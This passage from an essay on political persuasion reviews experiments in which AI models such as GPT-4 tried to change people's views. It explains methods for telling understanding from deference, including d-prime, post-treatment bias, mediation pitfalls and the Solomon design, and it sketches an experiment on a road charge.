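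The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. In the next experiment, the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (plausibly between −1.7 and 1.6). The AI without limits beat both by about 4 points.

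The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and their enjoyment fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

Another figure in the paper fits this account less well. Coaching raised the debaters' own claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The limited AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive. The paper relates persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so that doubling the number adds the same amount wherever one starts. If the AI's loss of 4.2 points came entirely from having fewer claims, then the gap between 4.6 and 12 should have been worth

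4.2 × ln(12/4.6) / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.6 points.

The measured gap in persuasiveness between the debaters and the limited AI was zero. The debaters may have made up for using fewer facts with better arguments, or the AI may have lost some persuasiveness by being brief and slow. Either way, the number of facts can't fully explain how persuasive each side was.

Accuracy seemed to matter little to the people being persuaded. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

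In a separate experiment, the AI gave people facts about what donations to Save the Children achieve before they chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Facts about the issue had been the least effective way to get people to sign petitions, so it may matter whether the facts describe the problem or what the person's own action would do about it. But this experiment didn't test an AI that used a different approach, so the facts may not be what made the AI effective.

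### Does thinking harder make people easier to persuade?

If people are weighing the evidence, how much they think about it should matter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to vary this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views on immigration in one experiment (1,862 people) and on politics in the classroom in another (1,819 people). Some people read a single message, either general or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI gave arguments. A last group had a six-turn *motivational interview*, a technique from counselling. The AI asked them questions and offered no new arguments, so that they would find their own reasons to change.

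The researchers expected the conversations to persuade people more by making them think harder, and they expected the interview to work best. Most of the approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither kind of conversation was clearly more persuasive than the single general message. The interview was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected a difference of 2 points.

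This result is weaker evidence against the value of thinking than it looks. A conversation doesn't necessarily make people think harder than a message does, particularly if they had to complete six turns before moving on. The AI also made much the same arguments in every condition. If those arguments were middling, closer thought could have won over some people and put off others, as the elaboration likelihood model allows, leaving the average unchanged. Argyle and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result and note that there are other ways to make people think.

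In the 2025 UK experiments, conversation did raise agreement more than a 200-word message, by about 3 points. The two results may differ because a conversation averaging seven turns has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, whereas Argyle and colleagues kept the content similar. The interview, which was often the least persuasive approach, was also the only one in which the AI added no arguments of its own.

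### Weighing evidence or being impressed by volume

These findings fit two different accounts of how people are persuaded. People may take each fact as a reason and adjust their view a little each time, as Nadia would. Or they may notice that the AI has a lot to say, conclude that its case must be strong, and defer to it without following the details, as Petra does with her economist. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data from the contest with experts can't distinguish between these accounts. They add a third possibility, that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to them.

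A comprehension test would help tell these accounts apart, because each predicts a different result. If people weigh the evidence, those who can explain how a fact bears on the policy should respond most to whether it is a good reason. If people are impressed by the number of facts, their views should change about as much whether or not they can explain any of them. If a single claim persuades people, they might fail a test on the whole conversation but do well on questions about the claim they say convinced them.

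Changes of mind that involve little thought usually fade sooner, so how long the effect lasts is another clue. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the contest, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders, which counts slightly against the idea that it had merely overwhelmed people. But the remaining effects were so small and uncertain that the comparison is weak evidence.

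The success of false claims doesn't favour either account, because a plausible claim that people can't check will also persuade those who weigh it carefully. But the two accounts predict different reactions to a correction. Suppose an AI makes 28 claims in favour of the road charge, and people then learn that one was false. Half the people are told it was the claim that traffic in New York sped up, and the other half are told it was the date the toll began. People who weighed the evidence should lose much more confidence in the charge after the first correction than after the second. People who were impressed by the number of claims should react about equally to both, because either correction leaves 27 claims.

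## What the studies can and cannot tell apart, and a design that combines them

Correcting one of an AI's claims would fill one gap in research on political persuasion, and the table shows others. Each row covers the main study or test in one line of research. "Partly" means the researchers measured something close to what the column heading describes, or didn't separate it from something else.

| Case | Recall | Reconstruction | Transfer | Deference | Framing | Discernment |
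|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 677-word text (Diakidoy and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution and climate science (Kahan) | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Mathematical proofs (Mejía-Ramos and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| An essay, a chatbot and a game (Alavi and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deliberative poll in Omagh | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
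| Debates about hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Debates about little-known topics (Carro and colleagues) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Political conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in more than two columns. Only the proof tests fully cover reconstruction and transfer, and hardly anyone doubts the theorems, so there was no belief change to measure. In the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, many people changed their minds, but nobody asked them to restate an argument or use it on a new case.

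None of these studies can clearly identify deference, because none gave people the same words attributed to different sources. A judge who sides with a wrong adviser may be deferring, or may have followed true but misleading evidence. The studies are only slightly better at identifying the effects of framing. Both Kahan and Costello's team reworded the statements that people judged, while Hackenburg's team changed how the AI argued, which also changed what it said.

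Some of these gaps don't matter. Khan's team wanted to know whether judges reach the right answer, and the judges' verdicts are enough to measure that. But we can't fill the gaps by combining rows. The students who could transfer a proof's method and the judges who could pick the honest debater were different people doing different tasks, so their results don't show whether being able to use an argument helps anyone tell a good argument from a bad one.

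### A message that persuades and a message that helps people discriminate

Suppose that two writers each argue for the road charge, and each produces a sound version and a flawed version. Every reader sees one version of one message. In a control group that sees neither message, 50 percent accept the conclusion. These are invented results:

| | Accept after sound version | Accept after flawed version | Average change from control | Gap between versions |
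|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 80% | 75% | +27.5 points | 5 points |
| Message B | 70% | 40% | +5 points | 30 points |

Message A moves agreement much more, but its readers hardly respond to whether the argument is any good. Message B produces better discernment.

*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends a gap of this kind as the main outcome for research on false news. If researchers ask only about false headlines, a warning that makes people distrust everything will look like a success. Such a warning could do more harm than good, because true news is far more common than false news. The paper also recommends examining each half of the gap separately. Message B raised acceptance of the sound version by 20 points and lowered acceptance of the flawed one by 10, but a different message could produce the same gap by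 raising acceptance of both.

Psychologists often measure discrimination with *d-prime*:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of people who accept the sound version and *F* the share who accept the flawed one. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0. For the two messages,

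A: d′ = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.75) = 0.842 − 0.674 ≈ 0.17

B: d′ = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78.

The formula comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists first applied to perception, such as hearing faint tones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning behind it. Applied to arguments, the theory assumes that each reader forms an impression of how convincing the argument is and accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Impressions vary from reader to reader along a bell curve. D-prime is the distance between the curve for the sound version and the curve for the flawed one, so a value of 0 means that readers can't tell the two versions apart.

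In more intuitive terms, the theory predicts that people who saw both versions side by side would pick the sound one about 55 percent of the time for message A and 71 percent for message B.

A second measure, *c*, shows how ready people are to accept an argument whatever its quality:

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Negative values mean that readers leaned towards accepting. The value is −0.76 for message A and −0.14 for message B, so A's readers were much more inclined to say yes to either version.

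Subtracting percentages is simpler, but it can mislead near the ends of the scale. If 99 percent accept a sound version and 94 percent a flawed one, the gap is 5 points, as for message A, but d′ is 0.77, almost the same as for message B. Using d′ this way assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Collecting ratings instead of yes-or-no answers lets researchers check that assumption.

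Group figures can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of message A's readers accept whichever version they read, while the other half accept the sound version 60 percent of the time and the flawed one 50 percent. The overall acceptance rates would still be 80 and 75 percent, but d′ for the more careful half would be 0.25. If each person read several arguments, some sound and some flawed, researchers could calculate d′ for each person.

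In real experiments too, groups with similar average agreement can differ in discernment. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, had 52 students rate arguments for a compulsory exam. Some thought their own university might introduce the exam, and others thought a distant one might. Average agreement was about 3.6 out of 6 in both groups. But the first group accepted strong arguments 32 percentage points more often than weak ones, compared with 16 points for the second group. Seeing an argument a second time raised agreement but had no clear effect on this gap. As with Petty and Cacioppo's materials, the gap may partly reflect what students like.

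### Comparing only the people who passed a test

If experimenters compare only the people who pass a comprehension test after reading a message, they undo the random assignment, because the message can affect who passes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people read the case for the road charge and a random half of them also get a clear explanation of it. Each half contains 100 people interested in transport, of whom 70 support the charge, and 100 who are not, of whom 30 support it. The explanation changes nobody's opinion, but everyone who gets it passes the test, while only the interested people pass without it.

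| | Support among everyone | Support among those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| With the explanation | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Without the explanation | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Among those who passed, support was 20 points lower with the explanation. This difference may not be due to the explanation, because the comparison is between a mixed group of people and a group of transport enthusiasts.

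Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals dropped participants or adjusted results based on something the treatment could have affected. They also ran an experiment to show how large the resulting error can be. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge in Colorado, which in some versions added that Donald Trump might nominate her to the US Supreme Court. The addition lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who afterwards placed her close to their own politics, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The addition had made Eid look more conservative, so the people who placed her close to themselves after reading it were already more conservative than those who did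 so without reading it.

Even when pass rates are equal, different kinds of people may pass in each group. Keeping everyone in the comparison and reporting test scores as a separate result avoids this problem. An experimenter who wants to know whether good readers respond differently can test participants' reading on another argument before assigning the messages. Reporting how opinions differ between people who pass and people who fail after the same message is still useful, as long as nobody concludes that passing caused the difference.

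### Treating mediation analysis as proof

Mediation analysis has a similar problem, because it compares people who have the same score on the mediator. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, uses the example of two calculus students, Alexa and Siri, to explain why this is misleading. Both studied for 28 hours, but only Alexa's class had weekly quizzes, which push students to study. Siri studied as much without them, so she probably likes mathematics more, and we should expect her to do better in the exam. Comparing students who studied for the same number of hours therefore underestimates the benefit of the quizzes and overestimates the benefit of studying. In Simonsohn's simulation, the analysis attributed the entire effect to the mediator, even though the mediator played no part in it.

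People who score well on a test about the road charge without being given an explanation are probably more interested in transport policy than people who needed one. If people with that interest also tend to like the charge, the analysis will overstate how much understanding the charge leads people to like it.

Many researchers skip this analysis and show only that their treatment changed the mediator. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove that this can neither establish nor rule out a mechanism without further assumptions. An explanation might improve understanding among people whose minds are made up, and win over others only because they like its tone. Understanding and support would both rise, although neither caused the other. Average understanding might also stay the same because the explanation helps some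 people and confuses others. The first group might support the charge because they now see its point, and the second because they no longer see its weakness. All of the added support would then come from changes in understanding. If the explanation can't make anyone understand less, however, finding no average effect on understanding does rule out understanding as the cause.

A better approach is to change understanding directly, by giving a randomly chosen half of readers an explanation that adds no new facts. This isn't conclusive either, because a helpful explanation may also make its author seem more trustworthy. Researchers can compare the explanation with an equally long passage on something else, and try several explanations that differ in how much they improve understanding. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021)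 proposes a method along these lines. If support rises most after the explanations that raise test scores most, understanding becomes a more plausible cause, though those explanations might also be the most likeable.

### Tests that change opinions

Asking people what they think can affect what they think next. Someone who has just rated the road charge may read an article about it more closely, or stick to her first answer to seem consistent. The *Solomon four-group design* measures such effects by randomly assigning people to four groups. In this example, with invented numbers, the final column gives average support after the experiment, out of 100:

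| Group | Rating beforehand | Message | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 68 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 52 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 60 |
| 4 | No | No | 50 |

Among people who gave a rating beforehand, the message raised support by 68 − 52 = 16 points. Among the others, it raised support by 60 − 50 = 10 points. Giving a first rating therefore made the message 6 points more persuasive, and raised support by 2 points even without the message. An experiment with only the two groups that gave a first rating would have overestimated how well the message works on people who haven't just answered a survey.

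The design needs many people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with 500 people per group has only about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the two effects.

Asking people about their beliefs more often gives a fuller record of how those beliefs change, but the questions themselves can influence the answers. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people rated their belief after every message from an AI. About half hardly changed their ratings, while the rest tended to change them a lot early on and then go partway back. A single final rating would have missed this partial reversal. Randomly leaving out the intermediate ratings for some people would show whether those ratings affect the final one.

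Questions about people's background can raise the same problem. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Kenyan experiment on campaign speeches about land rights. Asking people beforehand how secure their own land was might have made them think about the issue and so reduced the speech's effect. Asking afterwards would have let the speech affect their answers. The experimenters randomised the order, which helps to show how much the order matters but doesn't remove either bias. Asking such questions in a separate survey some time earlier should reduce both.

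### One experiment on the road charge

A single experiment could cover every column of the table. Suppose that 4,000 people read a short case for charging drivers to enter a city centre, and another 1,000 read about something unrelated. The case has two options for each of four features, and a computer picks each option at random:

- *Source*. The author is either a transport economist or a member of the public. Real people in both roles agree to lend their names to every version, and participants learn about this at the end.
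- *Wording*. The text says either that drivers will save ten minutes a day with the charge or that they will lose ten minutes a day without it.
- *Soundness*. Every version reports that traffic sped up by 11 percent when another city introduced a charge. In the sound version, that city had finished major roadworks a year before the charge began. In the flawed version, it finished them the same week.
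- *Explanation*. Readers get either a paragraph on how the premises fit together and what the traffic figure would have to show, or an equally long one on the history of tolls. Neither mentions the roadworks.

The sound and flawed versions of the argument differ by only a few words and include the same promised benefits, so readers can't prefer one because its benefits are greater. The experimenter should first check that careful readers can find the flaw when asked to look for it.

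The four features make 16 versions, but each comparison uses all 4,000 readers. For example, one compares the 2,000 who saw the economist's name with the 2,000 who did not. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points. The explanation would have to widen the gap between the sound and flawed versions by about 4 points for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting the change.

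A week before the reading, everyone answers a short survey about their interest in transport and their trust in economists, and takes a comprehension test on a different argument. A random half also rate the road charge, which creates the four Solomon groups. After reading, a random third rate the charge and then take a comprehension test, a third do these in the opposite order, and a third only rate the charge. The test asks for written answers:

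- *Reconstruction*. How is the charge supposed to speed up traffic, and why is that supposed to be worth the cost?
- *Judging the support*. How well does the other city's experience show that a charge works? Why?
- *Transfer*. A ferry is never more than half full. Does the same reasoning support a higher fare at eight in the morning? Why?

A good answer to the last question is no, because an extra passenger on a half-empty ferry delays nobody. The control group also answers the first and third questions, to show how well people do without reading the argument.

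A month later, everyone rates the charge again and takes a test with a new transfer question, perhaps about a library whose computers are all busy after school but free in the morning. The scores of people who skipped the first test show how much of the argument readers remember without that practice.

Some people won't come back, and analysing only those who do also selects people after the treatment. Researchers can offer a random sample of the dropouts more money to return. Montgomery and colleagues mention calculating how far the result would change if the answers still missing were as extreme as possible.

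### Scoring the written answers

Up to 5,000 people would write answers, too many for experts to mark cheaply. An AI model could mark all of them, and two people could independently mark a random 500. Neither the model nor the two people should be told which version a participant read. The marking scheme should give credit for linking fewer cars to faster traffic, and none for praising or criticising the charge.

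Simple agreement can make markers look more reliable than they are. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that each marker passes 80 percent of answers and that they agree on 90 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The two people's kappa gives a standard for judging the AI's.

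Researchers should also check agreement between the AI and human markers separately for each version of the text. The AI may give higher marks to answers that repeat phrases from the explanation, which would make the explanation look more effective than it was. It may also mark supporters of the charge more generously than opponents. Researchers can use the 500 answers that people marked to correct such errors. If the AI passes 61 percent of these answers in one group and people pass 55 percent, researchers should lower the AI's overall pass rate for that group by 6 percentage points.

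### How to read the results

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The economist's name raises support equally for the sound and flawed versions, and test scores don't change. | Readers deferred to the economist. |
| Support depends on whether the text mentions minutes saved or minutes lost, and test scores don't change. | The wording had a framing effect. |
| Support is higher than in the control group, but test scores are not. | The text persuaded people without teaching them the argument. |
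| The explanation raises test scores and widens the gap in support between the sound and flawed versions. | Better understanding improved discernment. |
| The explanation raises test scores but doesn't change support for either version. | People understood the argument better without finding it more convincing. |
| The explanation raises support equally for both versions, and test scores don't change. | The explanation impressed people without helping them understand. |
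| A month later, support is still above the control group's, but test scores are not. | People kept the belief after losing the reasons. |

Several of these could occur at once. Petra might defer to the economist while Nadia notices the roadworks, and the averages would show some deference and some discernment. An unchanged test score also does not rule out a small gain in understanding, since a test with only a few questions can miss it.

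If support is the same after the sound and flawed versions, readers' answers to the question about the other city help explain why. Readers who don't mention the roadworks probably missed the flaw. Those who do may support the charge for other reasons, such as cleaner air, and may be right not to change their minds over one bad piece of evidence.

Averages don't show how many people, like Owen, understand the argument and reject it. Researchers can report how many people score well on the test and still oppose the charge. Their answers to the question of whether faster traffic is worth the cost should show whether they object to the evidence or to the value judgment.

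The results would apply only to one argument about one policy. An economist's name might matter less in a dispute about religion, or more in one about medicine. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other arguments before drawing general conclusions about understanding and belief.

The explanation could also be useful without raising average support. Suppose that average support without the explanation is 62 after the sound version and 60 after the flawed one, and that with it, support is 66 and 54. The gap between the versions grows from 2 points to 12, but average support across both falls from 61 to 60, so an experiment that measured only agreement would suggest that the explanation did almost nothing.
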